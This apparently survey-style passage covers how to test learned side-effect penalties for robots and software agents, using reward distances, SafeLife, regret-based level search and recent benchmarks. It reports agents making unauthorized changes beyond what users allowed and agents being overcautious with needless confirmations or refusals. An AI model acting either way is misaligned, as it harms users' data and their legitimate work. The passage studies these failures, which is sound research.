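A designer may also want to compare whole penalties, for example those trained with different random seeds. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that does this without training an agent. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

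C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here s′ is the state after action a, γ discounts later rewards, and E is an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. This step removes *potential shaping*, extra reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. Shaping changes the rewards for individual steps but never changes which policy is best. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions (steps from one state to the next). The distance is

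D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A distance of 0 means that the standardized rewards differ only in scale or by a constant, and 1 means that they are opposites.

The result depends on which transitions are chosen. For example, a penalty on breaking fragile things can be compared with a penalty on breaking blue things, leaving out the standardizing step. If half the accidents in the comparison involve blue glass and half involve red rubber, the two penalties agree perfectly and the distance is 0. If 1% involve clear glass, 1% involve blue plastic and the rest are split evenly between blue glass and red rubber, the distance is 0.14. With equal numbers of all four kinds of accident, it is 0.71.

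Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward called Mirage. It matched the true reward in a maze everywhere except near one distant spot, which gave more reward than the real goal. Its measured distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement, 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, and 0.397 on a mixture that reached the distant spot more often. Agents trained on Mirage did far worse, with an average return of −30.4 compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

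Tien and colleagues found that the choice of states could reverse which of two learned rewards was closer to the true reward. In Feeding, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer than one learned from perfect labels on the states used for reward learning (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the states that agents visited later (0.164 against 0.130).

EPIC's standardizing step also pairs states that can't follow each other, such as a robot in the kitchen and then, one step later, in the bedroom. A learned reward wasn't trained on such jumps, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces the random next states with predictions from a model of how the environment behaves.

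The table compares two rewards learned for a version of Reacher, using transitions from random movement. DARD correctly ranked the reward that trained the better agent as closer to the true reward, while EPIC ranked it as farther away.

| How the reward was learned | EPIC | DARD | Agent's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From numerical rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

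DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. It is also unreliable when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward. A penalty that jumps when a vase breaks should provide enough contrast, but one that changes smoothly with distance from the vase might not.

Both distances also need many transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. A robot that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. Their alternative adds more averages to the standardizing step, so that missing transitions distort it less.

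Even a small distance is weak evidence of safety. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, but the bound is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1, it rules out no amount of loss unless the distance is below 1/8, even when the comparison covers the agent's behaviour perfectly. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type can guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

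EPIC also ignores scale, which is a problem for side-effect penalties. The distance between a penalty and its double is 0, even though doubling a penalty can change the robot's best route. The designer can compare the combined objectives instead, but the task reward they share may make different penalties look similar.

In a real home, there is no true penalty to compare the learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for groups of similar rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a larger group is more likely to be right. That reasoning fails if all the training data came from rooms where everything fragile was blue.

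### Training a robot in simulation

The check that takes the most work is to train a robot on the task reward and the penalty together, then watch what it does. This is still necessary when easier checks give good results. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) found that a reward model's scores on 250 recorded attempts only loosely predicted how well robots learned from it. In a cup-stacking task, the reward model Robometer gave about half the maximum score before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Training on that reward lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

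A robot's success rate can rise while its side effects also become more common. In simulation, Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle of several drawers. With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With a correct reward, the changes were 13.9 and 1.6 points. Penalty designers should therefore count each kind of side effect separately, including unnecessary detours around harmless objects.

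Luo and colleagues also found a way to predict such problems using 120 to 512 runs of the robot as it was before reward training. Training it once takes 5,040 runs. When training keeps the robot close to its original behaviour, an outcome initially becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for the runs it competes with. Predictions based on this rule held in all nine of their studies, and in seven of those studies the predictions were made before training.

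We can apply the rule to the combined objective. Suppose that half of a robot's runs follow a safe route of 12 moves, 30% break a blue vase, and 20% break the clear bowl, with the last two kinds of run taking seven moves each. With a penalty of 10 on blue things only, the totals are −12, −17 and −7, and the average over all runs is −12.5. Training should make the robot break the bowl more often and the vase less often.

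If the trained robot behaves badly, the designer should calculate the combined objective for the route it took and for a good route. If the bad route scores higher, the objective is wrong, and if the good route scores higher, the robot hasn't learned to find it.

An agent's good behaviour in one simulated house doesn't prove that its penalty is right. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent chooses correctly until A becomes unavailable, then chooses C, the worst option.

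### Choosing the repair

Different findings call for different repairs:

| Finding | Repair to try |
|---|---|
| Colour changes the penalty, and training included neither clear glass nor harmless blue objects | Add examples of both |
| Colour changes the penalty, and the designer is sure that it never matters | Remove colour or train the penalty to ignore it |
| Ownership never changes the penalty, but the household cares about it | Add ownership to the inputs |
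| The penalty stays with a place after the object moves | Add examples with the object elsewhere, and describe positions relative to objects |
| The penalty fails only at unusual speeds | Add examples at those speeds or limit the robot's speed |
| The good route has the higher total, but the robot doesn't take it | Keep the penalty and improve the robot's training |

Retraining a reward on new examples can help even when the examples don't come from the robot. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues retrained Robometer on failures from four sources, including a simulator and videos of people's hands. Average success across three real-robot tasks was 40% with the original reward and between 60% and 73.3% with the retrained ones.

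Sometimes the penalty needs both new examples and a new representation. In the laptop-and-cup experiment in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, every model trained on corrections to the robot's movements learned to avoid a place. The researchers then kept the robot's movement fixed and moved the laptop instead. From these examples, a model that used positions relative to each object learned approximately the right feature. The older network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, which received the objects' coordinates, still didn't connect the feature with the laptop.

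The error in Feeding involved a relevant input, and removing inputs can't fix that kind of error. The designer could instead add examples from behind the head or replace the signed difference with a distance.

A repair that works for a task reward can be wrong for a side-effect penalty. Luo and colleagues fixed the Robometer reward by re-rendering each run with every object not named in the instruction in its original place. In the cube task, training on the repaired reward raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated wrong-object stacks. But if the robot had broken a vase, the same procedure would show the vase unbroken on the table, erasing the side effect the penalty is supposed to detect. The designer could instead leave the broken vase in the picture and render every object in the same colour.

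After any repair, the designer should repeat the swap tests for every feature, because removing colour can increase the penalty's reliance on location or ownership. The new tests should use different kinds of objects from those in the added examples. If clear vases went into the training set, a clear lamp is a better test than another clear vase.

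## Testing on generated levels and unseen kinds of object

Swap tests compare scenes that a designer has prepared in matching pairs. To test a penalty on thousands of scenes, designers can use *procedural generation*, in which a program builds each level by making random choices, such as where to put walls and objects. The program rarely builds the same level twice, so a penalty can't do well by memorizing the training levels. Whether the new levels expose a spurious feature depends on what the program varies.

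### Four kinds of new case

Suppose the training house contains blue glass vases, which the owner doesn't want broken, and clear plastic bottles, which the robot may knock over. A designer can keep four kinds of case for testing, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

| What is new | Example | Spurious features the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The same vases and bottles in rearranged rooms | Location, nearby furniture |
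| Combination of known attributes | A clear glass vase | Colour, or any other attribute that the test separates from fragility |
| Instance of a known type | A taller glass vase with a ribbed surface | The exact shape, size or pattern of the training vases |
| Type of object | A glass bowl | The category "vase" and its usual outline |

A penalty on blue things would pass a test with new layouts. Cho and colleagues' navigation tests also varied the layout, rearranging coloured regions in a larger area.

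A designer needs easier tests as well as harder ones. A blue glass bowl is a new type of object, but a penalty on blue things would cover it. A clear glass bowl differs from the blue training vases in both type and colour, so if the penalty misses it, the designer can't tell which difference was responsible. Testing a clear vase as well as both bowls lets the designer tell them apart. If the penalty covers the blue bowl but misses both clear objects, it relies on colour, and if it covers the clear vase but misses both bowls, it relies on the category.

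A held-out type of object must be absent from everything used to fit the penalty, including the owner's answers and any artificial examples. If a vision-language model supplies the fragility scores, its training data probably included many glass bowls. The test then shows whether the whole system handles bowls, which is what the owner cares about, but not whether the penalty could have learned about them from vases alone.

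### Correlations that the generator builds in

A generator might choose each object's material first and then pick a colour from a list for that material. If the only colour listed for glass is blue, the generator will never produce a clear glass bowl, however many levels it builds. The new levels will all repeat the correlation between glass and blue from training.

Rare exceptions to the correlation between colour and fragility have little effect on the test score. Suppose each level contains three fragile objects, each blue with probability 0.99. About 3% of levels will then have a fragile object that isn't blue, and a penalty on blue things could fail in all of them and still succeed in 97% of the test. The designer should make the generator choose colour independently of material, or report results separately for the levels that break the correlation.

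*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a widely varied set of generated levels for studying side effects, and in some of these levels color is correlated with fragility. In the navigation levels, an agent has to reach an exit by crossing either a green pattern, which is fragile, or a yellow one, which grows back after a disturbance. A penalty that had only learned to protect green cells would still favor the correct route, even though it hadn't learned to protect fragile patterns.

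Wainwright and Eckersley partly anticipated this problem. They say that penalties used in training must not favour cells of a particular colour, and that it would be cheating to penalize an agent for disturbing green cells but not yellow ones. That rule can stop a designer from writing such a penalty by hand, but a penalty trained on people's reactions could learn to favour a colour without anyone intending it. Adding levels with fragile yellow patterns and robust green ones would reveal this.

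### How SafeLife builds and scores its levels

SafeLife's levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to its eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent can add or remove cells next to itself. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a blue target area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. Green cells have no effect on its reward.

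To generate a stable pattern, the program starts with a board and looks for cells that would change at the next time step. It picks one at random and alters a square next to it, choosing each possible alteration with probability proportional to

e^(−(y + p)/T)

Here y is the number of violations of stability that would remain after an alteration, p is a penalty that keeps any one type of cell from becoming too common, and T is a "temperature". Leaving one fewer violation makes an alteration about 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. Low temperatures tend to produce small, separate patterns, and high temperatures tend to produce sprawling ones. Once the board is stable, the program adds more cells until the pattern reaches a minimum density. A variant produces patterns that repeat every few steps.

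Side effects are hard to score in levels that contain *spawners*, which create new cells at random, because two runs can end differently even if the agent does nothing in both. After an episode, SafeLife therefore simulates 1,000 more steps from the final state, and another 1,000 from the state the level would have reached without the agent. It averages over each set of states to find how often each square contains each type of cell.

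The score is the *earth-mover distance* between these two averages, the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by n squares takes tanh(n/5) units of work, and creating or removing a cell takes 1. If the agent's actions shift a green cell by two squares, the score is 0.38. A shift of ten squares gives 0.96, nearly as much as removing the cell.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents on generated levels and tested them ten times on each of 100 fixed levels per type. Some agents also received a fixed-formula penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The scores below are shares of the maximum possible.

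| Task | λ | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | None present |
| Create patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | None present |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | None present |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | None present |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
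| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects while modestly reducing task performance. With spawners, it counted every new yellow cell as a change, so in the removal task the agent destroyed the yellow patterns to return the board to its starting state. Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so 0.91 is a very large side effect. In the navigation levels, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64.0% to 6.7% without reducing damage to green cells.

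The test levels came from the same kind of generator as the training levels and contained the same kinds of cell, so the tests covered new layouts but no unseen types of object.

### Moving a safety agent to another task

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, used SafeLife to test whether an agent can learn about side effects in one task and apply this in another. They trained a separate safety agent whose only reward came from SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal. A second agent learned the task while minimizing

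task loss + β · (distance between the two agents' action probabilities)

The task agent therefore had a reason to act as the safety agent would, unless the task reward justified acting differently. Suppose there are two actions, and the safety agent chooses the first 90% of the time while the task agent chooses it 10% of the time. The Jensen-Shannon distance, one of the distance measures in the study, is then 0.37, where 0 means identical behaviour and the maximum is 0.69.

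In the transfer tests, Miret and colleagues trained the safety agent on levels without spawners or other natural changes, then stopped its training. They used a safety agent trained on the removal task to guide an agent that created patterns, and one trained on pattern creation to guide an agent doing removal. In the most demanding tests, both the task and the dynamics changed, so a safety agent trained on removal in a static environment guided pattern creation in a changing one. Each test used 100 levels that weren't in the training set.

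The paper gives the scores as learning curves, without a table of final values. The transferred safety agents generally matched those trained from scratch, and matched or beat an ordinary side-effect penalty on some measures. The difference was clearest when the task was to remove patterns in changing environments. The agent with the ordinary penalty caused few side effects but failed to do the task, while all the agents guided by a safety agent learned it. When the task was to create patterns in changing environments, the transferred safety agents did about as well as the ordinary penalty, and those trained from scratch finished sooner.

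These comparisons may be optimistic because Miret and colleagues used the same 100 test levels to select the agents and to measure their performance. Every 100,000 steps, they evaluated the agents on these levels and kept the best version so far. Using a third set of levels for selection would have avoided this. The study changed the task and the dynamics but kept the same kinds of cell, so it doesn't show whether a safety agent that had learned to protect one kind of object would protect another.

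Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in four SafeLife tasks. Their agent caused between 27.8% and about 75% of the side effects caused by an agent without a penalty, depending on the task. In the task with spawners, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward of the agent without a penalty. But these main results come from the same levels the agents trained on, usually eight per run, so they don't measure generalization even to new layouts. None of the three SafeLife studies held out a type of object from training.

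### Searching for levels where two goals come apart

Random generation is inefficient when the informative levels are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training methods that search for such levels. The methods look for levels with high regret, here the shortfall from the best possible return:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

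Here θ is the level, π the agent's policy, π′ any other policy and V the expected total reward.

Suppose a mouse is being trained to find cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99.9% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner fails in the other 0.1%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, this lowers its average return by at most 0.001, so training may never correct the mistake. But in a level with reachable cheese elsewhere, its regret can be close to 1. A program that searches for levels with high regret will favour these, and training on them teaches the mouse to look for cheese.

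Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this argument. If levels that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can be nearly optimal on average. A policy that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret can't pursue the wrong goal in this way, provided the search covers every level the agent might face. The guarantee weakens when the agent can't observe something that matters, such as who owns a vase, because some regret is then unavoidable. The search may concentrate on levels with unavoidable regret, leaving the agent little reason to improve on others.

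The experiments used three mazes with 13-by-13 grids. In each, the researchers varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one. They tried 0%, 100%, and shares from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on 256 levels, most of which separated the goals.

| Maze | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed with random training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
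| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys even when there are too many | About 10% |

Langosco and colleagues needed only 2% in CoinRun. The threshold also depends on what the agent can easily detect. In the second maze, the dish appeared in six of the agent's input channels and the cheese in only one. When the dish also had only one channel, the agent was fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal at low shares, even with ordinary random training.

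The simpler search method stored high-regret levels from the random generator and trained on them repeatedly. The second method, ACCEL, also made random edits to stored levels. In the corner maze, every search method learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels separated the goals. When a program calculated the exact best return for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes, even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals.

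The best return in a level is usually unknown, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest return an agent had achieved there. This worked badly in the maze with keys and chests, where agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in the levels that mattered. The estimate made those levels look unpromising, and ACCEL did worse than random training.

The search is also limited to levels that the generator and the edits can produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls and starting positions but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. If the generator never produced such levels, the agent learned the wrong goal. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL found such levels even when the generator had produced none. Some trained agents still had "blind spots", cheese positions where they failed.

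Searching for levels with low return instead of high regret doesn't work. In the corner maze, usually about 80% of the levels this search stored were impossible, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent can't learn anything from those levels. Their regret is zero, because no policy could do better, so a search for high regret discards them.

### Using regret to test a penalty

The agents in these experiments received the correct reward even in rare levels, but for a household penalty there is no correct reward to compare against. If the program calculates regret with the learned penalty itself, a robot that perfectly obeys a penalty on blue things has zero regret everywhere, including in rooms where it breaks clear bowls.

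The designer can instead compare rival penalties that fit the owner's answers. Suppose a route through a clear bowl takes seven moves, a detour takes 12, and each move scores −1. Each rival penalty subtracts 10 for disturbing the objects it covers. A robot with a penalty on blue things takes the short route. Under a penalty on fragile things, that route scores −17 and the detour −12, so the robot's regret is 5. If the bowl is replaced with a blue vase, the detour scores higher under both penalties and the regret is zero. A search for levels with high regret would therefore find the one with the bowl, and the designer could ask the owner which penalty is right.

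As with CRED, the generator must be able to change colour without changing fragility. The designer also needs a separate random sample of levels to estimate how often the penalty fails, because the search selects levels for their potential to cause failure.

### Recent benchmarks for robots and software agents

Newer household simulators provide more realistic side effects than SafeLife. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, present 32 household tasks in which every object starts with a "health" of 100. Excessive force, heat, cold or liquid reduces it. For force, the damage at each step is

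Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

A fragile object has a low threshold and a high Λ, the rate at which damage accumulates. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, in 30 runs of each task. The table shows how often it completed four of the tasks, with and without counting runs that caused damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
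| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |

In a plate-placing task, subtracting damage from the task reward raised safe completion from almost 0% to over 80%. On a real robot arm, training on demonstrations filtered to exclude damage reduced unsafe behaviour from 75% to 15% of 20 trials. These results show that a correct damage signal can make robots safer. The experiments don't test whether a penalty learned from a few objects would work on others, because the simulator already has the damage settings for every object.

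A designer could use OopsieVerse to train a penalty on damage to some types of object, then compare its predictions with the simulator's damage scores for other types. The scores depend on physical settings, not colour, so recolouring an object wouldn't change its correct score. But people have to enter the settings by hand, so adding each type takes a lot of work. The scores also don't measure interference with a guest's belongings that leaves them undamaged.

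Other household benchmarks test related abilities. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests whether a robot refuses an instruction that would cause harm in a particular scene, including damage to property. It has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes two more benchmarks. SafeAgentBench has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. IS-Bench has 161 scenarios containing 388 risks. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) presents FailBench, which makes simulated robots fall, drop things or spill liquids to test how well they limit the damage. The paper notes that keeping robots further from objects restricts where they can work, which is also a drawback of false penalties.

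For software agents, a side effect might be an email to the wrong person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program flags almost any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, with individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included one. The rate was highest on ambiguous tasks, at 38.8%. For example, when two emails fitted the user's description, agents often forwarded one without asking which was meant.

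Listing what is allowed avoids having to list every possible side effect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a separate check of everything the agent did, because a marking scheme written in advance can't anticipate every unrequested purchase or subscription. *ClashBench* (2026) also tests for unintended side effects of harmless goals, in ordinary software work. These benchmarks measure agents' behaviour, so a designer would still have to add held-out types to find out what a learned penalty relies on.

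### How many types to test

The strength of a test on held-out types of object depends on the number of types, not the number of episodes. Suppose a designer tests ten types of fragile object in 100 levels each and finds no missed penalties. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the designer could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 0.3%. But a penalty that applies to a glass bowl in one room will probably apply to the same bowl in another, so the extra levels provide little evidence about whether it applies to lamps or picture frames.

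If a penalty misses a share u of all types, the chance of finding no misses among n randomly chosen types is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Types tested | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A penalty that misses a quarter of all fragile types could therefore still pass a test on ten types without a miss. Testing each type in several levels is still worthwhile, because a penalty may cover a bowl on a table and miss it on the floor. The designer should decide before the test what counts as a miss. For example, a type could count as missed if, in at least one level, the penalty is too small to justify the detour the owner would want.

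The calculation assumes a random sample. The designer could list the types of fragile object found in many homes and let a program draw from the list. Ten types that come to mind easily, or ten from one kitchen cupboard, don't justify the same bound. The bound also applies to the share of types missed, not the share of accidents. A single missed type could account for a disproportionate share of accidents if it is a wine glass that the robot passes every day. If the designer retrains the penalty after a miss, the next test needs new types, since the old ones have influenced the training.

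*Task Success Is Not Enough* applies the same principle to software. Its 201 tasks come from 47 templates, and tasks from one template have the same underlying trap. The researchers therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling templates, and they recommend not dividing a template's tasks between training and test data. Unauthorized changes were 30.3 percentage points more common in ambiguous tasks than in others. Even with 2,211 runs, the 95% interval for this difference is wide, from 9.7 to 53.1 points.

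The designer needs to test for missed and false penalties on separate samples and report the results separately. In a test with 30 fragile types and 270 harmless ones, a penalty that is always zero would be correct for 90% of the types but miss every fragile one. A penalty on touching anything would miss none but would wrongly penalize all 270 harmless types. To get an upper bound of 9.5% on both error rates, the designer needs 30 fragile types and 30 harmless ones, with no errors on either.

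Software agents can also avoid side effects by being too cautious, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures how often they ask unnecessary questions. In one experiment, requiring confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13–17 percentage points. Household benchmarks may need more harmless cases to measure overcaution well. If the 12 safe scenes in *Look Before You Jump In* were a random sample, a robot that correctly acted in all 12 could still wrongly refuse in up to 22% of safe scenes.
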